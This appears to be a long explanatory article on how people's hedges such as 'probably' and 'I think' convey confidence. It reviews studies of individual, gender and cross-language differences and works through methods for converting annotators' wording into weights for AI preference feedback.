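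Readers also agree less about negative phrases. In the main experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers took "likely" to mean 73% on average and "unlikely" to mean 29%, almost equally far from 50%. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 13.0 points for "likely" and 20.7 for "unlikely". "This answer is unlikely to be right" may therefore convey a number less reliably than "this answer is likely to be wrong".

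### Do fixed lists help?

An organisation can respond to such loose usage by publishing a list of approved phrases with a range for each, as Kent wanted to do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) names five expressions whose readings overlap enough across studies to serve as a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" is a doubtful choice because readings of it vary so widely.

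The US intelligence community now has such a list. It sets "likely" at 55–80% and "very unlikely" at 5–20%, for example. Wintle and colleagues tested the list on 924 members of the public, who read eight statements from intelligence reports. For each one, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full list, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw the range in brackets beside the phrase.

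The main measure was how much a reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader answers 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
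| Link to the list | 39% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap scores understate readers' accuracy. Someone who answers 60–75% for "likely" gets an overlap score of only 60%, even though that whole range is inside the official one. Readers' best estimates are a fairer measure, but about two in five still fell outside the official range when readers saw only the words. The link and the mouse-over did little, largely because about half of the people who had them never used them. An earlier experiment with phrases from international climate reports also found that numbers in brackets helped most.

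Researchers later tested NATO's list, which uses "likely" for 60–90% and "unlikely" for 10–40%, on about 1,200 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the list and then read an invented forecast about a group of civilians. When the forecast contained only the word, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About one person in nine answered 50% and gave no range around it, as if the word had no numerical meaning for them. The forecast said that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, which may have prompted some people to answer 50%. However, hardly anyone gave that answer when the forecast included the official range. The range alone worked as well as the range and the word together.

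A list of official ranges helps mainly when the numbers appear beside the words, and readers then rely mostly on the numbers. An annotation form could offer "probably (60–80%)" as an option, but an annotator who ticked it would in effect be giving a confidence rating. That would not help anyone interpret a "probably" in the annotator's own writing. These experiments tested only whether readers follow a list. A writer who knows the official range of "likely" may still choose the word out of habit.

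### What readers can't tell us

Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, note that most experiments have studied how people interpret phrases that express probability. Weighting feedback requires the reverse, because the collector already has the word and wants to know how sure the writer was when choosing it.

To study that choice, van Tiel and colleagues showed 255 people pictures of vases, each with 100 red and black marbles in varying proportions. Participants described the chance of drawing a red marble in their own words, without numbers. They produced 1,379 different responses, and the researchers analysed the 24 most common expressions along with "impossible" and "certain".

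The researchers then modelled how people choose a phrase. In their model, the probability that a speaker uses a phrase depends on how easily it comes to mind and how well it would help a listener work out the true chance. As an invented example, suppose there are only three levels of confidence: 50%, 70% and 90%. "Possibly" is true at all three, "probably" is true at 70% and 90%, and "almost certainly" is true only at 90%. A listener who knows nothing else has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right level from "possibly" and a one-in-two chance from "probably", and is sure to guess it from "almost certainly". If a speaker who is 90% sure chooses phrases in proportion to those chances, they will say "almost certainly" 55% of the time, "probably" 27% and "possibly" 18%.

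Several phrases may fit a 90% chance perfectly well, but the writer can use only one and prefers the one that tells the reader most. A membership function, which describes how well a phrase fits each probability, therefore can't simply stand in for the probability of choosing that phrase. If a writer rarely thinks of "almost certainly", they will use "probably" in most cases where "almost certainly" would fit, so their "probably" will indicate higher confidence.

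In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen illustrate the same point with imaginary speakers. Two of them use "probably" for any chance above 75% and "almost certainly" for any chance above 95%, but one dislikes saying "almost certainly". "Probably" suggests a 75–95% chance when it comes from the speaker without that dislike, but 75–100% when it comes from the other, who might avoid the stronger phrase even when it applies.

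The available alternatives affected real people's judgments too. Schuster and Degen asked 420 people what an adult would say to a child who wanted a gumball of a certain colour from a machine. Participants expected "might" over a wider range of probabilities when the choices were "You might get a blue one" and "You'll get a blue one" than when they were "might" and "probably". An annotation form that suggests phrases could similarly change what each phrase implies.

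Experiments with marbles and gumballs are a limited model of feedback because the speaker can see the chances, whereas an annotator has to judge how sure they feel. To find out how annotators use "probably", researchers would need to collect their confidence ratings along with their words.

### Working back from the word

With that information, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each level of confidence once the writer has used a word:

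P(*c* | *w*) = P(*w* | *c*) × P(*c*) ÷ Σ P(*w* | *c*′) × P(*c*′)

P(*c*) is how often the writer has confidence level *c*, and P(*w* | *c*) is how often they use word *w* at that level. The sum on the right, taken over every level, is how often they use the word overall.

Suppose a writer is always 50%, 70% or 90% sure, and suppose we know how often they say "probably" at each level:

| Felt confidence | Share of all judgments | Says "probably" at this level | Both together | Share of "probably" judgments |
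|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 70% | 30% | 40% | 12% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 42% |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. Its entries add up to 24%, so the writer says "probably" in about a quarter of all judgments. Dividing each entry by 24% gives the last column. The average confidence behind "probably" is then 0.083 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.417 × 90%, or about 77%.

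That is close to the 75% that Wark's analysts most often gave for "probably", but only by coincidence. Suppose the same writer moves to harder material, where they are 50% sure in half of the judgments, 70% sure in 30% and 90% sure in 20%. If they use the word as before, their average confidence when they write "probably" is now about 69%, but a fixed dictionary would give the same number for both batches.

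"Probably" also gives less information about the writer's confidence than it seems to. In the first batch, the writer's average confidence over all judgments is 76%, so seeing "probably" raises the estimate by less than a point. The word makes 50% confidence much less likely and 90% confidence a little less likely, and these changes almost cancel out. In the harder batch, "probably" raises the estimate from 64% to 69%. If the writer said "probably" equally often at every level of confidence, perhaps out of politeness, the word would not change the estimate in either batch, even if readers firmly agreed on its meaning.

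The figures in the third column are the hardest to get. Out of 100 judgments in the first batch, about 24 would contain "probably", and only two of those would come from the 50% level. A collector would need many hundreds of judgments with confidence ratings to measure how one writer uses one common word, and more for a rare word. Pooling judgments from several writers would be faster, but would work only if those writers use the word in much the same way.

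## How individuals differ in their use of hedges

Writers often use the same hedge differently. One annotator may write "I think" when nearly certain, another only when guessing, and a third may never write it. Each person's habits are fairly steady, though, so a collector who has enough of someone's feedback can learn them.

### Personal vocabularies

In an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, 20 people looked at wheels of chance and described the odds in their own words. The wheels showed only 11 different probabilities, but the participants used 111 different phrases. Each participant had a personal vocabulary, which is a person's set of hedges and boosters, ordered by strength.

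People also disagree about what shared phrases mean, as Rapoport's students did about "possible". For "very good chance", 44% of people judged that the phrase fit better as the probability rose towards 100%, while another 44% thought it fit best at a probability below 100%.

To find out whether such differences last, researchers have to question the same people more than once and separate the variation within each person from the variation between people. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) name only three studies that allowed this. One of them, Budescu and Wallsten's *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* (1985), found that people rank phrases in much the same order over time. In general, a person's reading of a phrase varies less from one occasion to the next than readings vary between people.

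The experiment with 111 phrases is a partial exception. For about half of the phrases, the probabilities the phrase described varied more within one person's use than between people. This doesn't necessarily mean that the participants were inconsistent. Someone who always says "likely" for anything from 60% to 85% is using the word consistently, even though it covers a wide range.

### Matching phrases by rank

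If people use different words for the same level of confidence, where a phrase ranks among those a writer normally uses may be a better guide to their confidence than the phrase itself. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested this idea with 29 students. Each student chose seven phrases they would normally use and ranked them from lowest to highest probability. They then used these phrases to describe 100 wheels of chance and 100 possible future events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. Later, the students gave a numerical probability for each event, which let the researchers see what probabilities each student meant by each phrase.

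The students chose 102 different phrases between them, and 64 of these appeared in only one student's vocabulary. Of the 38 phrases that at least two students chose, 25 had different ranks in different vocabularies. "Almost certain" came anywhere from third to sixth. Yet the students stuck closely to their own orderings. In 26 cases out of 29, the typical probability behind each phrase they used to describe events rose in exactly the order the student had given.

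The researchers then measured how far apart different students' phrases were, on a scale from 0 (the students used them for the same probabilities equally often) to 1 (their uses didn't overlap). For descriptions of events, the average distance was 0.37 between two students' fifth-ranked phrases, 0.56 between one student's fifth and another's sixth, and 0.87 between a fifth and a seventh. Phrases of equal rank thus had similar but not identical meanings, even when the words were different. The difference in rank also predicted these distances slightly better than two measures based on membership functions, which take much longer to collect.

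The design probably helped. Students filled in seven evenly spaced menus beside a scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers encouraged them to choose phrases for 0%, 50% and 100% first, which pushed everyone's fifth phrase towards the same part of the scale. *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004) didn't limit how many phrases each person could use. In three studies, converting one person's phrases into another's reduced errors, so the method doesn't depend on everyone having seven phrases. However, the participants judged only matters of chance, not how sure they were of their own opinions.

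### A worked example

Suppose two annotators, Tom and Maya, compare pairs of AI answers. Each uses five phrases and has ranked them by confidence. Tom has also rated his confidence many times, so the developers know how sure he is on average when he uses each phrase. They have no ratings from Maya.

| Rank | Tom's phrase | Tom's average confidence | Maya's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | "I think" | 55% | "hard to say, but" |
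| 2 | "probably" | 65% | "perhaps" |
| 3 | "pretty sure" | 75% | "it seems" |
| 4 | "clearly" | 85% | "I think" |
| 5 (strongest) | "definitely" | 95% | "probably" |

A naive translation gives a phrase the same meaning no matter who writes it. A rank-based translation replaces each of Maya's phrases with Tom's phrase of the same rank and uses his number for it. The last column shows what Maya would have said if the developers had asked her.

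| Maya's phrase | Naive translation | Rank-based translation | Maya's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hard to say, but" | None | 55% | 54% |
| "perhaps" | None | 65% | 63% |
| "it seems" | None | 75% | 77% |
| "I think" | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| "probably" | 65% | 95% | 92% |

The naive translation can't score three of Maya's phrases, and it underestimates her confidence by 28 points for "I think" and by 27 for "probably". If Maya writes "A is probably better" and Tom writes "B is probably better", the naive translation rates them as equally confident. The rank-based translation assigns 95% to Maya's choice and 65% to Tom's, which favors A.

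If the vocabularies differ in size, one solution is to match phrases by relative position. A phrase of rank *r* in a vocabulary of *n* phrases has the position (*r* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1). For example, the third of five phrases matches the fourth of seven because both are halfway up.

Rank matching works well here because Tom's and Maya's phrases cover the same range of confidence. Suppose instead that Maya judges only difficult legal answers and is never more than 80% sure. "Probably" would still be her strongest phrase, so the method would translate it as 95%. Ranks show the order of a person's phrases but not how much confidence the strongest one expresses. The developers would need at least a few confidence ratings from Maya to learn that.

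### A baseline and a slope

Rank matching needs one phrase per judgment, but a rationale may contain several hedges or none. A simple alternative is to count the hedges and describe each person with an equation:

*h* = *a* + *b* × *c* + *e*

Here *h* is the number of hedges in a rationale, and *c* is the writer's stated confidence, measured in steps of 10 points above or below 75%. A confidence of 85% gives *c* = 1, and 55% gives *c* = −2. The other terms differ from person to person:

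| Term | Meaning | Tom's value | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (*a*) | Hedges the person writes, on average, when 75% sure | 1 | About 25, for a margin of 0.4 hedges either way |
| Slope (*b*) | Change in hedges for each extra 10 points of confidence | −0.5 | About 45, for a margin of 0.2 either way |
| Noise (*e*) | Everything else that affects the count, such as tact, topic and length | Typically 1 hedge either way | About 50, to know its typical size within 20% |

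These sample sizes assume standard deviations of 1 hedge for the noise and 15 points for the person's confidence. With *n* judgments, the standard error is 1 ÷ √*n* for the baseline and 1 ÷ (1.5 × √*n*) for the slope, and the margins in the table are two standard errors. About 50 judgments with stated confidence would therefore be enough for a rough estimate of all three terms. Measuring how one person uses a single word takes many hundreds, but fewer are needed here because every rationale contributes to all three estimates.

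The slope is harder to estimate if a person's confidence hardly changes. If their confidence had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, the same precision would take about 400 judgments. Collecting ratings on a mixture of easy and hard items therefore helps.

Suppose Maya has the same slope as Tom but a baseline of 2, and each of them writes a rationale with two hedges. That is normal for Maya at 75% confidence. For Tom it is one more than usual, and without noise it would mean that he was only 55% sure. But some of the extra hedging is probably noise, so the best estimate is closer to his average. If Tom's average confidence is 75%, and both confidence and noise follow bell curves, the estimate of *c* is

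*b* × 1.5² ÷ (*b*² × 1.5² + 1²) × (*h* − *a*) = −0.72,

which puts his confidence at about 68%.

Some people may hedge just as often when they are confident as when they are unsure. If an annotator always writes "I think" out of habit, you can't tell from counting their hedges which judgments they doubt. Others may hedge more when they are confident, because they soften criticism most when they are sure of it.

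A collector without confidence ratings could subtract each person's average number of hedges from the number in each piece of their feedback. This removes differences in style between people, but also real differences in their confidence. If Maya hedges more than Tom because she understands the subject less well, her judgments should perhaps count for less, and subtracting her average would hide this. Confidence ratings can help show whether someone hedges more out of habit or because they are less confident, but only partly, since people also use confidence scales differently, as OpenAI found in its summary project.

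When an annotator has given only a few ratings, the collector can combine the slope estimated for that annotator with the group's average. Suppose the average slope is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, and a new annotator's first ten ratings give an estimate of −0.9, with a standard error of about 0.21. The standard error is close to the standard deviation between people, so the annotator's estimate and the group's average get roughly equal weight. The combined estimate is about −0.7, and it will move towards the annotator's own estimate as more ratings come in.

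### Gender, status and expertise

Collecting ratings would matter less if people's baselines were easy to predict from who they are. Gender is the best-studied possible predictor. In 1973 the linguist Robin Lakoff (not the Lakoff who wrote *Hedges*) proposed that women speak more tentatively than men because their position in society is subordinate. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) tested this by combining 29 studies of face-to-face conversation, with 3,502 participants in total.

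Leaper and Robnett found that women used more tentative language than men, but the average difference was only 0.23 standard deviations. It fell to 0.12 when they removed the most extreme fifth of the samples. Their definition of tentative language also includes intensifiers such as "so" and "really", which are closer to boosters than to hedges. Intensifiers showed the largest difference, 0.38, compared with 0.15 for hedges such as "I guess" and "kind of".

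A difference of 0.15 standard deviations is almost useless for predicting how one person writes. If hedging follows a bell curve among both women and men, a randomly chosen woman will hedge more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time, and gender accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Adjusting an annotator's weight by gender would therefore do little good and would be unfair to everyone who doesn't fit the pattern.

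The difference also depends on the setting. It was 0.31 among undergraduates and 0.10 among other adults, but all the studies of undergraduates took place in laboratories, so age may not be the reason. Writing may also differ from speech. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes a study in which Nicholas Palomares asked people to write emails. Men and women were equally tentative on gender-neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant. Palomares concluded that people become more tentative when a topic seems inconsistent with their gender. If so, one person's baseline can change from topic to topic.

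One person may also hedge more than another because they feel less confident, which would not be a difference in baseline. A Harvard Business Review article, *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, mentions that data scientists at the question-and-answer site Quora found that women there used uncertain words more often than men even when they were just as confident. That would be a difference in baseline, but a brief mention in a magazine is weak evidence for it.

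Some researchers think status explains the gender gap, and have suggested renaming "women's language" as "powerless language". If they are right, the gap should be larger when women talk to men than when they talk to other women. Leaper and Robnett found no significant difference between mixed and same-gender conversations, although only five samples were purely same-gender. They suggest that women's tentative language reflects sensitivity to other people rather than a lack of assertiveness.

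According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people are more likely to hedge when they address someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that the choice of expression can depend on whether the other person is cooperative. A person's baseline for hedging therefore depends on the audience, and one measured in peer reviews may be wrong for anonymous annotation forms.

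Expertise doesn't give people a common vocabulary either. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Canadian and British intelligence analysts how well different probabilities fit common phrases. These are the averages and standard deviations of the best-fitting probabilities:

| Phrase | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
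|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 36.5% (27.8 points) | 28.3% (22.4 points) |
| Likely | 73.3% (18.7 points) | 74.4% (9.8 points) |
| Very likely | 86.0% (11.3 points) | 82.9% (8.4 points) |

Both groups of analysts varied more on "unlikely" than the members of the public in Wintle and colleagues' study, whose answers had a standard deviation of 20.7 points. The tasks were different and each group had only about 30 analysts, but there is no sign that professional experience had produced agreement on the word.

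Even experts who have learned a fixed meaning for a hedge may not apply it outside their field. In forecasts of rain, the US National Weather Service allows "chance" only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. Wallsten and Budescu describe a study in which weather forecasters interpreted the same word in medical statements. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained and 18% for severe effects from a flu shot. A collector who measures an expert's vocabulary on one subject should check it again before using it on another.

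### How listeners learn a speaker's habits

People can quickly adjust to another person's vocabulary, at least in simple experiments. In their first gumball experiment, Schuster and Degen also found that people differ in how they expect a stranger to use hedges. One participant expected the adult to say "probably" only if more than 75% of the gumballs in the machine were the colour the child wanted, while another expected it at just over 50%.

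They then showed 80 new participants 20 short scenes each, in which a real speaker on video talked to a child about the gumballs. Half of the participants saw a cautious speaker and half a confident one. The table shows the percentage of gumballs in the colour the child wanted when the speaker used each phrase:

| Phrase | Cautious speaker | Confident speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "You might get…" | 60% (10 scenes) | 25% (5 scenes) |
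| "You'll probably get…" | 90% (5 scenes) | 60% (10 scenes) |
| "You'll get…" | 100% (5 scenes) | 100% (5 scenes) |

Afterwards, participants saw new machines and divided 100 points between "might", "probably" and "something else" to show what they expected the same speaker to say. For a machine with 60% of the right colour, people who had watched the cautious speaker gave more points to "might", and people who had watched the confident speaker gave more to "probably". They also adjusted their expectations for percentages they had never seen that speaker describe.

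Participants might have learned only that one speaker preferred "might" and the other "probably", since each speaker used their preferred word twice as often as the other word. Schuster and Degen therefore ran the experiment again with 80 more people and 25 scenes, in which both speakers used each word ten times. The difference was smaller but still clear, so participants had learned something about when each speaker used a word, not just how often. In a further experiment, the earlier scenes changed how people interpreted the speaker's words. Schuster and Degen's model predicts that "probably" should suggest a higher chance when the cautious speaker says it.

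In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, listeners formed separate expectations for different speakers. This may be harder for some listeners than for others, since Schuster, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*, link adaptation to the ability to update working memory. A program that stored a baseline and slope for each annotator would not have this difficulty.

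Listeners also make assumptions about speakers whose habits they don't yet know. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a study in which people heard implausible sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Listeners more often assumed that a speaker meant "to the daughter" when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. Readers might similarly pay less attention to whether an annotator wrote "might" or "probably" if they think the annotator is still learning English.

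Learning a writer's habits from real feedback is harder, because readers can't see the writer's confidence the way participants could see the gumballs. An editor who reads fifty reviews by the same person may learn that the reviewer often writes "probably", but not how sure the reviewer is each time.

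## How languages and cultures differ in hedging

Pooling feedback from many people partly cancels out their individual hedging habits, but not the habits that a whole group shares. Annotators often come from many countries, as NVIDIA's did for HelpSteer3, so a collector comparing their hedges needs to know whether a hedge keeps its strength in translation, whether people hedge equally often in different languages, and how they hedge when they write in a second language. These questions are separate, since two languages could have exact equivalents for "probably" and people could still write it twice as often in one of them.

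### Do translated hedges mean the same?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each of its probability phrases an official range. For example, "likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" means more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a 2014 test of these phrases, with almost 11,000 usable responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability that each one conveyed. In every sample, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

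This shared tendency partly reflects the official ranges, which Budescu considers too extreme for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Readings also differed between languages, but they differed less when participants saw the official range beside each phrase than when they had to look the phrase up in a list.

The researchers also drew up new ranges based on how Americans ordinarily read the phrases, and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of those readers' estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, so most still fell outside even though all the groups spoke English.

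Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, looked more closely at two countries. They asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in the Chinese city of Jinan what probability an expert would mean by each IPCC phrase. They then repeated the study with 80 visitors to a London park and 105 visitors to a park in Jinan. The Chinese participants read the phrases in Chinese, and these were their median answers for the three strongest:

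| IPCC phrase | Chinese version | Official meaning | Students in Jinan | Park visitors in Jinan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | *jīhū quèdìng* | Over 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | *hěn kěnéng* | Over 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | *kěnéng* | Over 66% | 50% | 50% |

With "about as likely as not" excluded, the British students' answers were on average 32 points away from 50%, compared with 20 points for the Chinese students. The gap was smaller among the park visitors, at 24 points for the British and 19 for the Chinese. The British visitors also placed "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" closer to the middle than the Chinese visitors did. One British visitor, thinking aloud, said that "exceptionally" sounded very positive. The large, consistent differences were at the top of the scale, so the results don't show that Chinese readers find every probability phrase vaguer.

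Some of the trouble comes from translation. *Kěnéng* is also an everyday word for "possible" or "may", and English-speaking readers also take "perhaps" to mean about 50%. The Chinese readers may have understood *kěnéng* correctly, and the IPCC may have paired it with the wrong English word. For "unlikely", the IPCC's Chinese report used a phrase that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students took it to mean a 0% chance. Harris and colleagues replaced the phrase with a better translation for their main analysis.

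The study couldn't separate the effects of translation from those of culture, and a perfect translation may not exist. It cites an earlier study by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for chances anywhere from 20% to 95% and came up with fewer probability phrases than English speakers did. Asking bilingual people to assign probabilities to the phrases in both languages would help, since both numbers would then come from the same person.

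Translation software faces the same choice as the IPCC's translators. Suppose an annotator writes in Chinese that an answer is *kěnéng* wrong, and a developer translates the comment into English before scoring it. Wark's intelligence analysts would most often have read "might be wrong" as 50% and "is likely wrong" as 70%, so the software's choice of words could change how confident the same annotator appears.

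### Seven languages, 64 raters

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied how people interpret a much wider range of hedges. They had the language model GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence, from very unsure to highly confident. Native speakers of seven languages each rated 80 of these answers in their own language. For each answer, the raters gave a lower and upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think it was right. The table shows the average interval in each language, its midpoint, and the number of answers for which the raters' intervals split into two clusters.

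| Language | Raters | Average interval | Midpoint | Answers with split raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 9 | 34–60% | 47% | 20 of 80 |
| German | 10 | 37–61% | 49% | 3 of 80 |
| French | 10 | 37–63% | 50% | 4 of 80 |
| English | 10 | 39–61% | 50% | 11 of 80 |
| Chinese | 8 | 41–66% | 53% | 1 of 80 |
| Hindi | 7 | 39–68% | 54% | 10 of 80 |
| Italian | 10 | 47–69% | 58% | 11 of 80 |

The languages differed most at the extremes of confidence. Italian and Hindi raters gave higher numbers to the least confident answers, and Japanese raters gave lower numbers to the most confident ones. For answers of moderate confidence, only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly.

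There are too few raters to conclude that a hedge is worth 11 points more in Italian than in Japanese. The same people rated all 80 answers in a language, so one generous rater raises the whole average, and adding more answers would not help. If the languages did not differ but raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest and lowest of the seven language averages would still typically be about 9 points apart, with about nine raters per language. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the typical gap would be about 4.5 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the 11 points between Italian and Japanese.

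The raters also read different sentences, because GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language instead of translating one set. Its Italian hedges may therefore have been firmer than its Japanese ones. Terranova and colleagues checked the English and Italian answers by hand and the others by translating them back into English. Native speakers did not vet all seven sets before the ratings began, so some unnatural wording may have survived.

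Another problem is that the researchers removed raters who failed attention checks, for example by giving a highly confident answer a minimum below 40%. Some were presumably careless, but others may have read the words in an unusual way, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. The checks removed three of the ten Hindi raters and none of the Italian ones.

The raters judged how sure an AI model seemed, which differs from reading human feedback. Someone who thinks chatbots always sound too confident might discount "I am certain" from a chatbot but not from a colleague. The raters also didn't use hedges to express their own doubts. The results are a reason to test a conversion table in each language, but the table's numbers can't come from them.

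Japanese raters disagreed about sentences with two hedges, such as one that means "I can't assert it, but it may be a ...". Some rated the confidence it expressed as close to zero, while others rated it as low to moderate. This split is informative even with so few raters, because an average of about 20% might not describe either group.

### How often writers hedge in each language

Most comparisons of how often people hedge use research articles. Vold, in *Modalité épistémique et discours scientifique*, compared articles in French, Norwegian and English, and found that French-speaking authors used significantly fewer markers of uncertainty than the other two groups. The difference was larger in linguistics than in medicine. This suggests that the French language itself is not the cause, since doctors and linguists have the same words available. Vold points out that medicine is the more international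 discipline, so its authors may follow more similar conventions.

Medical authors mostly used the markers to hedge hypotheses and conclusions or to point out the limits of their methods. Linguists did both, but they also used the markers to soften criticism of other researchers. Some of the gap between languages may therefore come from different customs for disagreeing in print rather than different amounts of doubt.

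A count of hedges also depends on what the researcher includes. Rodić (2025), in *Authorial stance in scientific writing*, compared 124 articles in English, German and Serbian, and found the most markers of the author's stance in German and the fewest in Serbian. These markers included devices that leave out the author, which were especially typical of German, while authors writing in English preferred more personal ones. Searching only for translations of "I think" would probably undercount hedges in German. In Japanese, according to Terranova and colleagues, people often weaken a statement with a particle at the end of the sentence, which a list of adverbs would miss.

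None of these researchers measured how sure the authors were, so we can't tell from their counts whether French authors hedge less at the same level of confidence. Published articles are also a poor guide to the notes of an annotator who has two minutes for each comparison and doesn't have to satisfy a journal. But the counts do show that it is unsafe to assume equal rates of hedging.

### Writing in a second language

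Many annotators write in English although it isn't their first language. They might carry over hedging habits from their first language, copy those of native English speakers, or use whatever hedges they know.

In *The relationship between L1 and L2 stance use in novice academic writing*, Jadoulle and Paquot (2026) tested the first possibility by comparing one French and one English academic text from each of 25 French-speaking students in Belgium. The students' rates of hedges and boosters did not differ significantly between the two languages. In English, they used both less often than native English-speaking students did. The median was 2.2 boosters per 1,000 words in their English texts and 2.5 in their French ones, compared with 7.3 for the native speakers.

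A program that counted only hedges would therefore make these students look surer than native speakers, while one that counted only boosters would make them look less sure.

The evidence that habits carry over is only suggestive. The students averaged about 0.9 more hedges per 1,000 words in English than in French, and a sample of 25 is often too small to detect a real difference of that size. The counts also leave out "may", "might" and other modal verbs, which are among the most common hedges in English. And the averages hide individual differences, since some students used more boosters in English and others used more in French.

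Other researchers compare second-language writers with native speakers who did a similar task. The best-known of these studies, Hyland and Milton (1997), compared exam scripts by Hong Kong and British school students. *Epistemic Markers in NS and NNS Academic Writing* (Vandenhoek, 2018) reports that the two groups used epistemic markers about equally often, but the Hong Kong students used 60% more markers of certainty. They must therefore have used fewer hedges, and a count of these markers would make them look like the more confident group.

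It would be a mistake to correct for this by treating every second-language writer as less sure than they sound, as the other comparisons in Vandenhoek show. McEnery and Kifle studied Eritrean university students, Oh studied Korean ones, and Vandenhoek studied nine advanced students from continental Europe and their native English-speaking classmates in Ireland.

| Second-language writers | Their markers per 100 words | Native speakers' markers per 100 words | Second-language writers' markers of certainty |
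|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong school students | 1.83 | 1.82 | 60% more than native speakers |
| Korean students | About 2.8 | About 2.8 | 9% more |
| Eritrean students | 1.99 | 3.12 | About half as many |
| Advanced European students | 1.00 | 1.15 | Nearly the same |

The researchers used different lists of markers, so rates can be compared only within a row. Even so, the last column shows that no single correction would suit all four groups, because one that made the Hong Kong students more comparable with native speakers would make the Eritrean students less so.

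Vocabulary is one plausible cause of these differences. Chen notes that English has more than 350 words and phrases for doubt and certainty, and that textbooks and teachers give learners little help with them. A learner who knows "maybe" and "must" but not "presumably" can express fewer degrees of certainty. Vandenhoek reports that Chen also found that Chinese learners used these words and phrases more like native speakers as their English improved.

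Even advanced second-language writers may avoid particular hedges. In Vandenhoek's own study, the native speakers used "think" ten times and "believe" eight times, in both cases mostly with "I". The nine second-language writers never used either verb that way. They may have learned that academic writing should be impersonal. If annotators have learned the same rule, the absence of "I think" from their rationales will be weak evidence of how confident they are.

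Differences within a group can be much larger than these differences between groups. In 31 undergraduate theses by Lithuanian students, the rate of markers ranged from 0.29 to 2.5 per 100 words. An annotator's country, like their gender, is therefore a poor substitute for information about the individual. But a small error per person can still matter if it goes in the same direction across a group.

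### One conversion table, two groups

Suppose a developer collects judgments in English from two groups of annotators, all of whom are 80% sure of their answers. Group A tends to state opinions plainly, while group B tends to write "I think". The developer uses the same table to convert both groups' wording into weights.

| Wording | Weight in the table | How often group A uses it | How often group B uses it |
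|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 0.6 | 20% | 60% |
| No marker | 0.8 | 50% | 30% |
| "definitely" | 1 | 30% | 10% |

Group A's average weight is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.82. Group B's is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70. Under this table, group B has about 15% less influence than group A, although the two groups are equally confident.

Suppose that 100 people in group A prefer one answer and 110 people in group B prefer the other. Group B's answer wins by a simple count, but group A's wins by about 82 to 77 with the weights. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would give the same result, because the error doesn't average out. The error does the most harm when the groups want different things, for example if one prefers formal answers and the other casual ones. A model trained on the weighted feedback would learn group A's preferences partly because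 of how people in that group write.

### Testing for equal measurement

The conversion table would be fair if people with the same felt confidence chose the same words equally often in both groups. In symbols, for every word *w*, confidence level *c* and group *g*,

P(*w* | *c*, *g*) = P(*w* | *c*).

Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. As with individuals, comparing how often the groups hedge isn't enough to test it, so the developer also needs confidence ratings.

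One simple test extends the equation for a single person's hedging, with its baseline and slope, to two groups:

*h* = *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* × *g* + *f* × *g* × *c* + *e*

As before, *h* is the number of hedges in a rationale, *c* is stated confidence in steps of 10 points above or below 75%, and *e* is noise. *g* is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If *d* is not zero, group B has a different baseline, so its members write more or fewer hedges than group A at 75% confidence. If *f* is not zero, group B has a different slope, so its hedging changes more or less steeply with confidence. If both are zero, this hedge count measures confidence the same way in both groups, on average.

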